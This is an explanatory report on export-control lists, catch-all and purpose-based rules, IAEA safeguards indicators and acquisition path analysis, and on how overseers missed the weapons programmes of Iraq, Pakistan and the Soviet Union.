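None of the criteria directly measures how many harmless buyers want an item, although this largely determines how many false alarms the item will cause. The groups address this indirectly, as a matter of trade. One aim in the Australia Group's *Background Paper* is that licensing should not impede normal trade for legitimate purposes. Wassenaar comes closest to a direct test. Its members watch the dual-use items on its "sensitive list" more carefully, and that list should not include materials or components in general commercial use.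 A shorter "very sensitive list" contains items essential to the most advanced military capabilities.

Even a clear specification can cover something other than what its drafters intended. Evans distinguishes an object from its description, which companies, officials and scientists may each read differently. In 2019 the NSG amended an entry on tritium plants because the old wording could be read as covering purification systems that the members had not meant to control. It also replaced an outdated unit of measurement in another entry to close a possible legal loophole.

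The criteria leave room for judgement, and outsiders can't use them to predict exactly what a group will list. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, still sees value in publishing them because they give other countries some idea of what to expect. The Australia Group also revises its criteria, and Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024) reported that members had updated them at a meeting in June 2024.

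### Rules about purpose

Dual-use goods were hard to list long before nuclear technology existed. In the seventeenth century the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius divided goods into those useful only in war, those useless in war, and those useful in both war and peace. Evans describes how the 1909 Declaration of London turned this division into three lists for naval blockades. The declaration let any state move goods to a stricter list on its own. During the First World War states did this until nearly all trade counted as contraband, and naval officers could no longer use the lists to identify which cargoes mattered.

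Governments can instead control items by their purpose. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item when someone knows or suspects that it is for a weapon. The NSG adopted one in 2004 for items that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a nuclear explosive. Wassenaar's members agreed on a narrower version in 2003. It applies to military end uses in countries under certain arms embargoes, and each government defines "military end use". The authorities can tell an exporter that a sale needs a licence, and an exporter who knows of a military end use must tell the authorities.

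Catch-all controls cover everything from steel pipe to software, so a buyer cannot avoid them by choosing a product just outside a list entry. But they give exporters much less certainty. A company can check an order against a list by reading the specification, but to apply a catch-all control it has to know something about the customer.

Catch-all controls let governments act on a suspicion, but governments still need lists or some other source of information to form one. When a factory orders a listed machine, an official sees the application even if everyone believes the factory is honest. An order for an unlisted machine reaches an official only if somebody already has a reason to worry, such as an intelligence report or an odd request from the buyer.

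The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further by including purpose in its definition of a chemical weapon. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, which implements the treaty there, all such chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds "types and quantities" that fit it. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

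Waterworks use chlorine to make drinking water safe, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. It is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists, called schedules, but under the Convention a state that holds chlorine to gas people has a chemical weapon. The same rule covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules either when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the Convention already banned their use as weapons. Its members added such agents to the schedules the following year.

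This breadth reduces clarity, because a chemical test does not reveal an owner's purpose. The reference to types and quantities helps, because an inspector can compare a stock with the business it is supposed to serve. A waterworks with far more chlorine than its customers could need would need to explain the excess. It is harder to judge small amounts this way, or chemicals that a large industry uses in bulk.

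The Convention therefore uses both methods. The general-purpose criterion defines what is illegal, while the schedules list particular chemicals for declarations, routine inspections and trade restrictions. This helps any overseer, because a gap in the schedules makes a weapon harder to notice but does not make it legal.

### The dispute over intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added controls related to "intrusion software", according to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The term covers programs that get past a computer's defences to take data from it or change how it runs. One aim was to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The controls applied to systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the software itself.

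Security researchers complained that the entry also covered their defensive work. A researcher often has to write code that exploits a flaw to prove it exists, and then send the details to the company that can fix it. The researcher, the company and the affected customers may be in different countries. Under a broad reading of the entry, a researcher could need an export licence before giving a warning, and the delay would help attackers. The objections became especially strong in 2015, when the US government published a draft rule to put the entry into effect. After hundreds of critical comments, the government went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry.

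In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording on software that controls an intrusion. The main fix was an exception based on purpose, like the later ones for graphite and heavy water. The original entry described a technique accurately enough, but attackers and defenders both use it. The exemption distinguishes between them, but an official then has to judge whether someone who claims to be disclosing a flaw really is.

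### Complaints that the lists are out of date

Critics often fault all these groups for failing to keep up with technical change. Brockmann reports that outside observers think the groups take too long to identify emerging technologies and agree on controls. The critics blame this on the groups meeting only once or twice a year, deciding by consensus and lacking support from senior politicians. The NSG took three years to fully review its lists, finishing in 2013 with 54 amendments.

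Brockmann attributes the delay partly to slow committees and partly to the difficulty of writing an entry for a new technology while its defining features are still changing. If a group acts early, its entry may soon describe the wrong thing, but if it waits for the technology to settle, the item may already be widely available outside the group, which counts against listing it under Wassenaar's criteria.

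SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm peace research institute's review of 2025, reports that Russia vetoed several additions to Wassenaar's lists and that a growing number of states and the European Union adopted their own controls on those items. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* lists quantum technology, advanced chipmaking tools, and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as the main areas affected since 2022. National controls avoid the veto, but exporters may face different rules in different countries, which the groups exist to prevent.

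The groups reply that they do keep up. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes a systematic review of both its lists. That year members updated entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, among others, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had any military significance. Removing old entries matters because each one creates work and false alarms. But none of the changes named in the statement concerns the three areas where, according to EMSNow, the veto has stalled progress.

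The Australia Group calls itself "agile and responsive" to emerging technology. That description fits it better than Wassenaar, partly because Russia is not a member of the Australia Group, and Brockmann finds that it has been the most consistent of the groups at agreeing on changes. After its June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group (2026) announced further updates to its lists and said its experts had discussed the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, but it did not announce any controls specific to AI.

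Faster decisions would still leave much technical work outside the lists. Brockmann recommends that the Australia Group explain the limits of list-based controls more openly and make more use of other methods for transfers of knowledge, which may involve only a file or a conversation. The NSG exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn how something behaves and not for a specific practical aim. Many early steps in a dangerous project could fit that description. Export controls also generally apply only when goods or knowledge go abroad, so a licensing office may never have anything to examine if a research agent does all its calculations for a customer in the same country.

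## How nuclear inspectors weigh and combine indicators

An export licensing office sees only proposed exports. IAEA inspectors work inside the countries that use nuclear technology, and can compare what they find there with trade records, satellite images and the government's own reports. Each year they have to decide what they can conclude about a country's nuclear work from many pieces of information, most of which mean little on their own.

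### From counting material to judging a whole country

Inspectors originally relied on accounting for nuclear material. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the non-proliferation treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which requires it to report all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then check each plant's material balance, which compares what the plant acquired with what it used, shipped out or still has in stock. If more is missing than measurement error can explain, they investigate where it went.

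Bookkeeping can track only the nuclear material that someone has recorded. Safeguards agreements always allowed the IAEA to check that a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. But for many years the agency looked mainly at the material and plants that governments had declared, according to its 2013 report to its governing board, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level*. It changed this approach after failing to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

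From the late 1980s, inspectors followed the "Safeguards Criteria", which set out how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of plant. The IAEA acknowledges in a follow-up report, *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development* (2014), that the criteria listed what inspectors should do but not what each activity was meant to detect. Inspectors therefore concentrated on completing the list.

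At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. It could introduce some measures under the existing agreements, such as using satellite images and wiping surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material. Others needed new legal powers. In May 1997 the board approved a model for these, the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to adopt alongside its main agreement. A government that does so has to:

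- report on every part of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste
- report research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material
- report the manufacture and export of sensitive nuclear equipment
- give inspectors access at short notice to any building on a nuclear site, and let them take samples elsewhere when they consider it necessary.

The nuclear fuel cycle is the chain of processes that turns mined uranium into reactor fuel and handles the fuel after use. The rule on research may be the most useful one for catching a programme early, because it covers work that begins long before inspectors have any nuclear material to count.

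With this extra information, the IAEA could consider a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, an approach it began calling the State-level concept in 2004. In every country with a comprehensive agreement, inspectors try to detect diversion of declared material, secret use of declared plants, and undeclared material or activity elsewhere. Their methods can differ by country. Material accounting is still at the core of the system, and most of the information still comes from governments' reports and the IAEA's own checks.

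Governments' reports are useful evidence partly because inspectors can check them against each other and against other records. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving around 700,000 accounting entries a year. Its staff matched one country's record of a shipment with the recipient's, and compared partners' accounts of joint research. They also compared reported stocks of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines use it as shielding. A country that has such machines but reports no depleted uranium has probably just forgotten to include it, but inspectors can still use an ordinary medical directory to find the gap in its declaration.

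### The Physical Model

To recognize undeclared work, analysts need to know what each part of the fuel cycle looks like. The IAEA's reference work for this is the Physical Model, which it first drafted in the late 1990s as part of Programme 93+2. The model has a separate volume for each major step of the fuel cycle (Feldman and Reed, 2017, *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis*). Inspectors and the teams that evaluate each country use the model.

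The fullest public description of the IAEA's Physical Model is *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value* (Reed and Feldman, 2021). Reed and Feldman work at American national laboratories and wrote largely outside the IAEA's process for revising the model. They explain that the model lists indicators of each process under equipment, materials and techniques. Many indicators come from the export-control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the model also covers research and the manufacture of specialized equipment.

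IAEA staff and outside consultants rate each indicator as strong, medium or weak by how well it distinguishes a particular step of the fuel cycle.

These ratings help analysts identify a technical process, but not whether its purpose is peaceful or military. A strong indicator of uranium enrichment suggests that someone is enriching uranium or preparing to, which a country may do legally if it declares the work. Analysts then check whether the country has declared anything that would explain the indicator. They rely less on judging purpose than export officials do, because a secret enrichment plant would break the agreement whatever its purpose. The method is less decisive at the earliest stages, when a country may be buying dual-use equipment it doesn't have to report.

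According to Reed and Feldman, analysts also use the model to check scale. Suppose a country declares a small enrichment laboratory but buys enough equipment for a factory. Each purchase might fit the declaration even though the total does not. Analysts can find the mismatch only if they keep a record of earlier purchases and know roughly what a laboratory needs.

The public descriptions give no formula for combining the ratings. An analyst with one strong and four weak indicators has to judge what they mean together, including whether the weak ones have a common cause. Ruan, Liu and Carchon (2002), in *Synthesis and evaluation analysis of the indicator information in nuclear safeguards applications*, proposed a more formal method based on the Physical Model. They divided a country's nuclear activities into levels and built up an overall judgement from the lower levels. They used verbal ratings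 instead of exact probabilities, which suits a field with few known cases to count.

### Mapping the paths to weapons material

Analysts also use the model for acquisition path analysis, in which they look for every technically plausible sequence of steps that a particular country could take to obtain material for a nuclear weapon. Each sequence is called an acquisition path. The analysis does not cover building the weapon itself.

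The IAEA gives the example of a country that has declared a research reactor and a uranium processing plant. One possible path has two steps at declared sites and two at secret ones.

| Step | Where it would happen | What inspectors try to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium | Declared processing plant | Material missing from the accounts |
| Make the uranium into targets for the reactor | Secret workshop | Undeclared manufacturing |
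| Irradiate the targets to produce plutonium | Declared research reactor | Misuse of the reactor |
| Separate the plutonium | Secret plant | Undeclared reprocessing |

The analysts ask what the government could do with its technology, regardless of whether it intends to follow the path, and then what evidence each step would leave. This gives inspectors a reason to look for that evidence even in a country that nobody suspects.

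A path with several steps gives inspectors several chances to detect it. Suppose they have a 30% chance of noticing each of four steps, independently of the others. Their chance of missing all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so they have about a 76% chance of noticing at least one. That chance would be lower if a government that hides one step well tends to hide the others well too. Noticing a step helps only if someone recognizes it as part of the path.

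The IAEA has recently made this analysis more uniform. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised procedure, finished in 2024, in which analysts estimate how long each path would take. Near-term paths take two years or less, medium-term paths two to five years, and long-term paths five years or more. Inspectors put more effort into short paths and those that involve the most sensitive materials or processes. Analysts set a target for each step so that together the targets meet the path's detection goal.

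Analysts estimate the times with a model of a secret plant that has standard processing speeds. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped design the model and specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a country would need to build and run such a plant. Two teams studying similar countries should now reach similar estimates. The accuracy of the estimates is harder to check because few countries have built secret plants that could serve as a test.

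### What the ratings leave out

Reed and Feldman think the strong, medium and weak ratings leave out information that analysts need. The ratings don't show whether an indicator is necessary to the step. If a component can be made from either of two materials, neither is necessary, however specific it is to that step. The ratings also don't show whether something matters to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated, is used in several enrichment methods and in other parts of the fuel cycle. It is therefore only a weak indicator of any one process, but an inspector who found it unexpectedly would always want to know why it was there.

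The difference between a specific indicator and a necessary one is clearest when the indicator is absent. Imagine two items, with invented figures:

- Item A appears in 30% of secret programmes and 1% of other projects.
- Item B appears in every secret programme and 50% of other projects.

Finding item A multiplies the odds of a secret programme by 30, while finding item B only doubles them. But failing to find item A after a thorough search lowers the odds by less than a third, because most secret programmes do without it. If an equally thorough search doesn't find item B, there is no programme. A scale based only on discriminatory value would rate A far above B, although B is the better item to look for when inspectors want to rule out a programme.

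This matters most early in an investigation, when analysts have a few scattered signs and must decide what to look for next. Reed and Feldman argue that knowing which items are necessary would help analysts choose. They base this argument on how analysts work and do not report any investigation that went wrong because of the current ratings.

Reed and Feldman also criticize the model for concentrating on plants already operating at industrial scale. It covers research and dual-use equipment, but its structure makes information about a plant's earlier phases harder to find. For example, a machine that makes parts for enrichment equipment is evidence of preparation, but an analyst who pictures a working enrichment plant may give it too little weight because it would never be found there. Reed and Feldman propose arranging each process by phase, from research and construction through operation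 to closure, and letting an indicator's rating change between phases.

By the time a plant looks like its description in the Physical Model, its owners may be close to having the material they want. To act earlier, an overseer has to rely on research, recruitment and purchases of machine tools, which have more innocent explanations than other kinds of evidence. Rearranging the model would help analysts connect these signs and see which later steps they could lead to, though it would not make the signs more specific. The revised path analysis does part of this by considering what a country would need before it could build a secret plant.

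### What the inspectors conclude

If a country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Its staff must first complete their evaluation and find no sign of diverted material or of undeclared material or activities. If the country has no Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw a conclusion only about the material the country has declared.

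In 2024, 137 countries had both agreements, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, explains that the remaining country received no conclusion because it still had an outdated agreement for countries with little nuclear material. That agreement suspends most of the IAEA's rights to check.

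The number of countries receiving the broader conclusion barely changed in 2025. In June 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that inspectors had again drawn it for 75 countries and were still evaluating 63. An unfinished evaluation does not mean that inspectors suspect a country of wrongdoing. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion because wartime conditions kept inspectors from some of its declared material, although they found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme.

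These totals show how often the IAEA is satisfied, not how often it is right. Inspectors could find no sign of undeclared work either in a country with no secret programme or in one that hides its programme well.

The conclusion also affects later inspections. Under the system the IAEA described in 2013, inspectors did not have to pursue every aim on every path each year in a country for which the agency had drawn the broader conclusion. This frees staff for work elsewhere, but if the conclusion is wrong, they are less likely to discover the mistake. The revised procedure limits this risk by requiring some coverage of every path.

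The IAEA does a large amount of work to reach its conclusions, but that work is spread thinly across many countries. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) cites a video shown at the symposium that put the 2025 total at nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 countries. The IAEA also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images.

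Even a good list of indicators has limited use without access. In 2025 the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several plants, and it could not verify the country's highly enriched uranium. In June 2026 its Director General told the board that inspectors had stopped all work in Iran in February because of the war and had since made one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026). The inspectors knew which material they wanted to see, so better indicator ratings would not have solved the problem.

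### The dispute over judging whole countries

The IAEA had used the State-level concept for years before it became controversial. In 2012 the member states asked the IAEA to explain it, which led to the 2013 report. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, described the reaction as "decidedly vitriolic". Some governments even questioned measures the IAEA had used since the early 1990s.

Critics objected that judging a country as a whole could be subjective or discriminatory. Two countries with identical legal duties might receive different amounts of inspection because IAEA officials viewed them differently. Using information from other governments added to this concern, since a rival could supply a false or selective report. Some also questioned whether the IAEA was giving itself powers that its members had never granted. The argument continued at the General Conference in September 2014, where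 Brazil and others proposed wording for a resolution on safeguards (IAEA, 2014).

The IAEA held six technical meetings with its members that year before publishing its long reply. It stated that the concept created no new rights or duties and that inspectors would treat countries with the same type of agreement consistently. It also limited the differences they may take into account to six factors:

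- the country's type of agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about it
- its nuclear industry and related technical abilities
- the quality of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether inspectors can use certain methods there, such as remote cameras
- how well the country and the IAEA cooperate
- the IAEA's past experience of inspecting there.

The IAEA insists that these factors are objective and exclude politics. This claim is easiest to accept when the factor is a country's technical abilities. A country with an enrichment plant has a shorter path to weapons material than one with a single small reactor, and the agreements call for inspections to concentrate on the most sensitive stages of the nuclear fuel cycle. Treating the two countries identically would waste effort on one or neglect the other. The IAEA now says it aims to "differentiate between States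 without discrimination".

Assessing cooperation leaves more room for opinion. An official can count late reports and delayed visas, but has to judge whether a government has answered a question satisfactorily. Officials also have to judge information from other governments, some of which the IAEA acknowledges has turned out not to be credible. The agency says it first raises any concern with the country itself. If a sample contains unexpected particles, staff likewise check for a wrong label, a laboratory error or contamination before they treat the result as a sign of secret work.

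The standard times and targets in the revised procedure address part of the objection by leaving less to each team's discretion. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the procedure to 45 countries. It reports that nearly all of them could expect the same number of field checks as before or fewer, while a few needed slightly more. It also describes the results as consistent and reproducible. This is good evidence that teams are following the same rules, but a reproducible method can still miss the same kind of programme every time.

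Governments and outside researchers cannot judge for themselves whether the IAEA weighs indicators fairly and accurately, because the most useful evidence is confidential. The IAEA consults each government about its approach to that country, especially about fieldwork, but the approach itself is an internal document, so a government that suspects unequal treatment cannot compare its own file with another country's. The Physical Model contains technical details that are hard to find in public, and the evaluations draw on information that the IAEA has promised to protect. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often strong indicators led to real discoveries, how many false alarms weak ones caused, or whether two teams would combine the same indicators in the same way. Publishing the ratings and evaluations would allow these checks, but it would also reveal to a government with something to hide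 which purchases attract the most attention.

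## Weapons programmes that the indicators missed

The IAEA's evaluations are confidential, but several weapons programmes that overseers missed have since come to light. Inspectors, official inquiries and historians have published much of what was visible at the time and who knew about it. The programmes of Iraq, Pakistan and the Soviet Union show three causes of a miss:

- The revealing items or activities are not on anyone's list of indicators.
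- People notice indicators, but nobody puts them together.
- Somebody puts them together, but nobody acts in time.

### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq belonged to the non-proliferation treaty and had accepted safeguards. According to Thome (1992), a former member of the team that later investigated the country, the IAEA knew only what it learned from inspecting the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) reports that Iraq did much of its secret work in undeclared buildings at the same centre, and that the programme went undetected for a decade.

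Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames a shared assumption that countries would keep their promises. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, adds that member states had never given the agency the political support or money to search for secret plants.

Suppliers sold Iraq much of what its weapons programme used. Iraq made trigger-list equipment from unlisted dual-use goods, so a supplier could follow the trigger list exactly and still help to equip the programme.

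Some governments had longer control lists than the international one, so gaps in that list were only part of the problem. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns for stricter export controls, examined 771 licences that the US Commerce Department approved for Iraq between 1985 and August 1990. A committee of several agencies was supposed to judge the nuclear risk of sensitive exports, but it reviewed only 24 of the 771. The selection also made little sense, since the committee saw an application from Iraq's atomic energy commission for a $24,390 computer but did not see the same buyer's application for a $2.8 million computer.

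The Wisconsin Project wrote after the war, when it was much easier to tell which buyers mattered. It says Commerce should have referred a number of computer sales to the Energy Department, including small orders from the University of Baghdad and the ministry of education. Even in Iraq, a computer was a weak indicator of a weapons programme, and carefully reviewing every order would have produced many false alarms.

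The buyer's name could be much more informative. Commerce approved $200,000 worth of computers for Al-Qaqaa, which the Wisconsin Project identifies as Iraq's nuclear weapon design laboratory, without consulting the Energy Department or the committee. The group also reports that American intelligence knew by the mid-1980s that many of the importers were fronts for nuclear and missile sites. Commerce held the order records, so it and the intelligence agencies needed to share information. When the CIA called the export agencies to a special meeting on Iraq in early 1989, Commerce refused to attend because its "judgment might be contaminated".

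Britain had a similar problem with Matrix Churchill, a company that sold machine tools to Iraq. The judge Sir Richard Scott led an inquiry into such exports. The government's response in Parliament (Hansard, 1996) accepted his finding that junior ministers had approved the company's licences without seeing intelligence reports that showed the tools' intended military use. The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* (1996) reports that such intelligence did not reach the right people partly because the responsible officials in the Foreign Office and the export licensing unit were at times still waiting for security clearance to read it.

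Scott's findings also suggest that some people knew enough to act. In the same parliamentary debate, the opposition politician Robin Cook quoted Scott's view that the intelligence was "so strong" that ministers who still called the tools possibly civilian were in effect turning a blind eye. Both findings can be true of different people at different times. The Matrix Churchill case concerned Iraq's arms production in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the nuclear programme.

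Supplier governments shared even less information with one another than their own departments did. Strulak notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines provided for members to consult, but that for many years they did so only in occasional bilateral talks about particular cases. A government could see what its own companies sold to Iraq, but not how those sales combined with other countries' sales.

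In November 1990, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. *Case Study*, a chapter on Iraq by a later presidential commission, explains that they reached this estimate because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. Most outside experts were also unworried. London Review of Books (1991) quotes a Library of Congress brief from the same month, which concluded that Iraq "probably will not be able to" build a nuclear weapon "for many years".

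After the war, the American agencies learned that the programme went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". Iraq had pursued many methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) judges that the main programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. After the invasion, Iraq began a crash effort to make one or two weapons from enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards, but it could not have finished them before 1991.

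The experts were right that Iraq had no bomb in 1990, and the date in the American estimate may have been only a few years too late for the main programme. The more serious mistake was to treat the lack of visible signs as reassuring when inspectors checked only declared material and suppliers did not pool their records.

Baute argues that the IAEA could have recognized the programme before the invasion of Kuwait. It would have needed a fuller declaration from Iraq, the many public sources available in the late 1980s, and information from other governments. This is plausible, although Baute was defending the wider powers that the IAEA later obtained through its safeguards reforms. Even with those sources, the analysis might have taken years. After the war, inspectors had unconditional rights of access but did not get Iraq to admit until 1995 that the Al Atheer site was its centre for weapons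 development.

### Pakistan's early purchases

Pakistan never joined the non-proliferation treaty, so most of the early evidence about its enrichment programme came from people and purchases. The programme used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were developing the technology jointly in a project called URENCO, and the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for one of the project's Dutch contractors from 1972 to 1975.

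*The Khan Affair* (2021) summarizes a British government file on what went wrong. Khan received secret documents to translate that his clearance did not cover, and his employers let him take work home. Colleagues saw him with a notepad in a production area, and it later emerged that he had asked staff to photograph drawings. The Dutch became suspicious and removed him from the project in 1975. He then returned to Pakistan to run its enrichment programme, but he could still visit the Netherlands because officials did not understand how serious the case was until 1979.

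The file covers only the British side, but the mistake it describes could easily happen elsewhere. Officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see technology useful for nuclear weapons. But clearance checks and controls on the spread of such weapons had different purposes, so passing a check did not establish whether Khan should have had access.

In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from the British arm of Emerson, an American company. An inverter controls the speed of an electric motor. Most inverters have ordinary uses, such as running lifts, but some types suit centrifuges. British officials had reasons to suspect that the inverters Pakistan wanted were for an enrichment plant, but they saw no legal way to stop the sale and did nothing to restrain it.

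The British described this episode in a note to the US State Department in March 1978, when Pakistan asked Emerson for more. The note is attached to a memorandum in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (Locke, 1978). Locke, the American official who received the note, replied that the United States had "no information" of any Pakistani work on centrifuges. Britain had by then suspected such work for about two years.

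According to the National Security Archive's *Electronic Briefing Book No. 333* (2010), American analysts assumed from 1974 to 1978 that Pakistan would build a bomb with plutonium rather than enriched uranium. They recognized in 1974 that a country might try to build a secret centrifuge plant, but thought it "highly unlikely" that one could do so without giving them some indication. They did not discuss whether that indication might come too late.

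The National Security Archive also published an earlier study by Union Carbide, a US Atomic Energy Commission contractor, which warned that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build such a plant. But the United States had been working with its allies since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret (Burr 2019, *Maintain Impediments*), and this may have made analysts too confident that nobody else would obtain it. The IAEA's later method of mapping every plausible path, including the unlikely ones, is partly a protection against this kind of mistake.

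Britain brought inverters under export control on 9 November 1978, according to Hansard (1979), where a member of Parliament complained that a third of the Emerson order had already left for Pakistan. By then, British officials had concluded that a series of "piecemeal" purchases probably served a single enrichment plant. The National Security Archive's *Electronic Briefing Book No. 352* (2011) describes their assessment, which they shared with Washington.

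Britain and the United States asked other suppliers to help, with mixed results. A West German diplomat replied that his country had "more than adequate controls", although Pakistan had already bought significant dual-use equipment there. Swedish officials worried about how to control goods that were not on the trigger list. In January 1979, ten months after Locke's memorandum, Saunders and Pickering told the US Secretary of State in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (1979) that Pakistan was "moving rapidly and secretly" and might be able to make a nuclear explosive within two to four years.

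The United States cut off aid to Pakistan that April. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, better relations with Pakistan became a higher priority in Washington. American diplomats made about 300 protests and requests to suppliers over three years, hoping at least to delay the programme and make it more expensive. They knew what Pakistan was building, but they could not get enough other governments to stop it, and their own government had competing aims.

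### Why the suppliers stopped meeting

The Nuclear Suppliers Group would have been an obvious place to discuss Pakistan's purchases, but it held no full meetings between September 1977 and 1991. Only one working group met in that time, in mid-1978.

Strulak blames commercial interest and cites as an example the argument over full-scope safeguards, a rule that a country must accept inspection of all its nuclear activities before it can buy nuclear goods.

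*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) gives a more political account, based on British archives. France had not joined the non-proliferation treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale. The Carter administration was more interested in stopping plants that recover plutonium from used fuel, and moved that discussion to a separate international study. French officials also feared that another meeting would make developing countries think the suppliers were uniting against them. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted the meetings to continue.

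Both accounts treat full-scope safeguards as central to the dispute and differ mainly about motives. The motives are hard to separate because a government that rejects a strict condition on principle also keeps its customers. Stewart has the better documents, but they mostly record what French officials chose to tell the British.

Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods if it had kept meeting. Such coordination would probably have helped, but perhaps not by much. When Britain approached other suppliers in 1978, it preferred to speak to them separately, partly because the group included the Soviet Union and British officials did not want Moscow to exploit the matter. West Germany's confidence in its own controls would have been an obstacle in a meeting too.

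Members knew about the gap in the list. They had discussed "grey area" goods between 1975 and 1977, and in 1979 a British official explained that treating every such export as sensitive would penalize honest trade, while accepting any reasonable stated purpose might let some goods go to a weapons programme. In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, but the resulting measures were limited because the committee could cover only specially designed items. The suppliers did not agree on a dual-use list until 1992.

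### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and has no inspectors. At about the same time, the Soviet government greatly expanded its secret work on biological weapons. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and also made vaccines and medicines. Its fermenters, microbiologists and secure laboratories had a believable civilian purpose, so they were weak indicators of a weapons programme even for someone who knew about them.

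Outsiders did have suspicions, mainly about military sites. In the spring of 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology centre. In 1980, the United States publicly raised the possibility of an accident with a biological weapon. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock.

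The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and worked out where the victims had been shortly before they fell ill. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military centre. One victim's address would have revealed little, but together the addresses pointed to the source. The information had existed since 1979, scattered among families, doctors and Soviet officials, but foreign investigators could not collect it until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

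The outbreak revealed very little about the civilian institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of them in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had believed. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied any offensive work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme that year.

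Pasechnik and Alibek's central claim is secure, because the two senior insiders made it separately and the Russian government admitted it. The details are less certain, because defectors can exaggerate, Western governments could not check everything the two men told them, and Russia never opened its main military biological sites to foreign inspectors.

### How the causes combine

| Programme | Not on the list | Seen but not combined | Combined but not acted on |
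|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Dual-use goods used to make listed equipment | Export offices had the orders, while intelligence agencies knew about the buyers | Some warnings about Iraqi buyers did not stop sales |
| Pakistan | Inverters | Britain suspected a centrifuge plant in 1976, but an American official had no information in 1978 | Suppliers responded slowly, and US priorities changed |
| Soviet Union | No agreed indicators or inspections under the treaty | Facts about the Sverdlovsk victims stayed scattered | American accusations in 1980 led to no inspection |

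All three causes contributed to each miss, so correcting one would not have been enough. A longer list might have caught the inverters in 1976, and it would have given British officials the legal power they lacked. It would have helped much less with Iraq's computers, which already needed American licences. To catch those orders, an official needed to connect them with what someone else knew about the buyer. Longer lists can make this harder, because they give the same officials more harmless orders to read.

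In the Soviet case, Western analysts' main problem was lack of access. They could have had an excellent list of indicators for a biological weapons programme and still been unable to tell whether a vaccine institute was part of one, because they could not go inside or question its staff.

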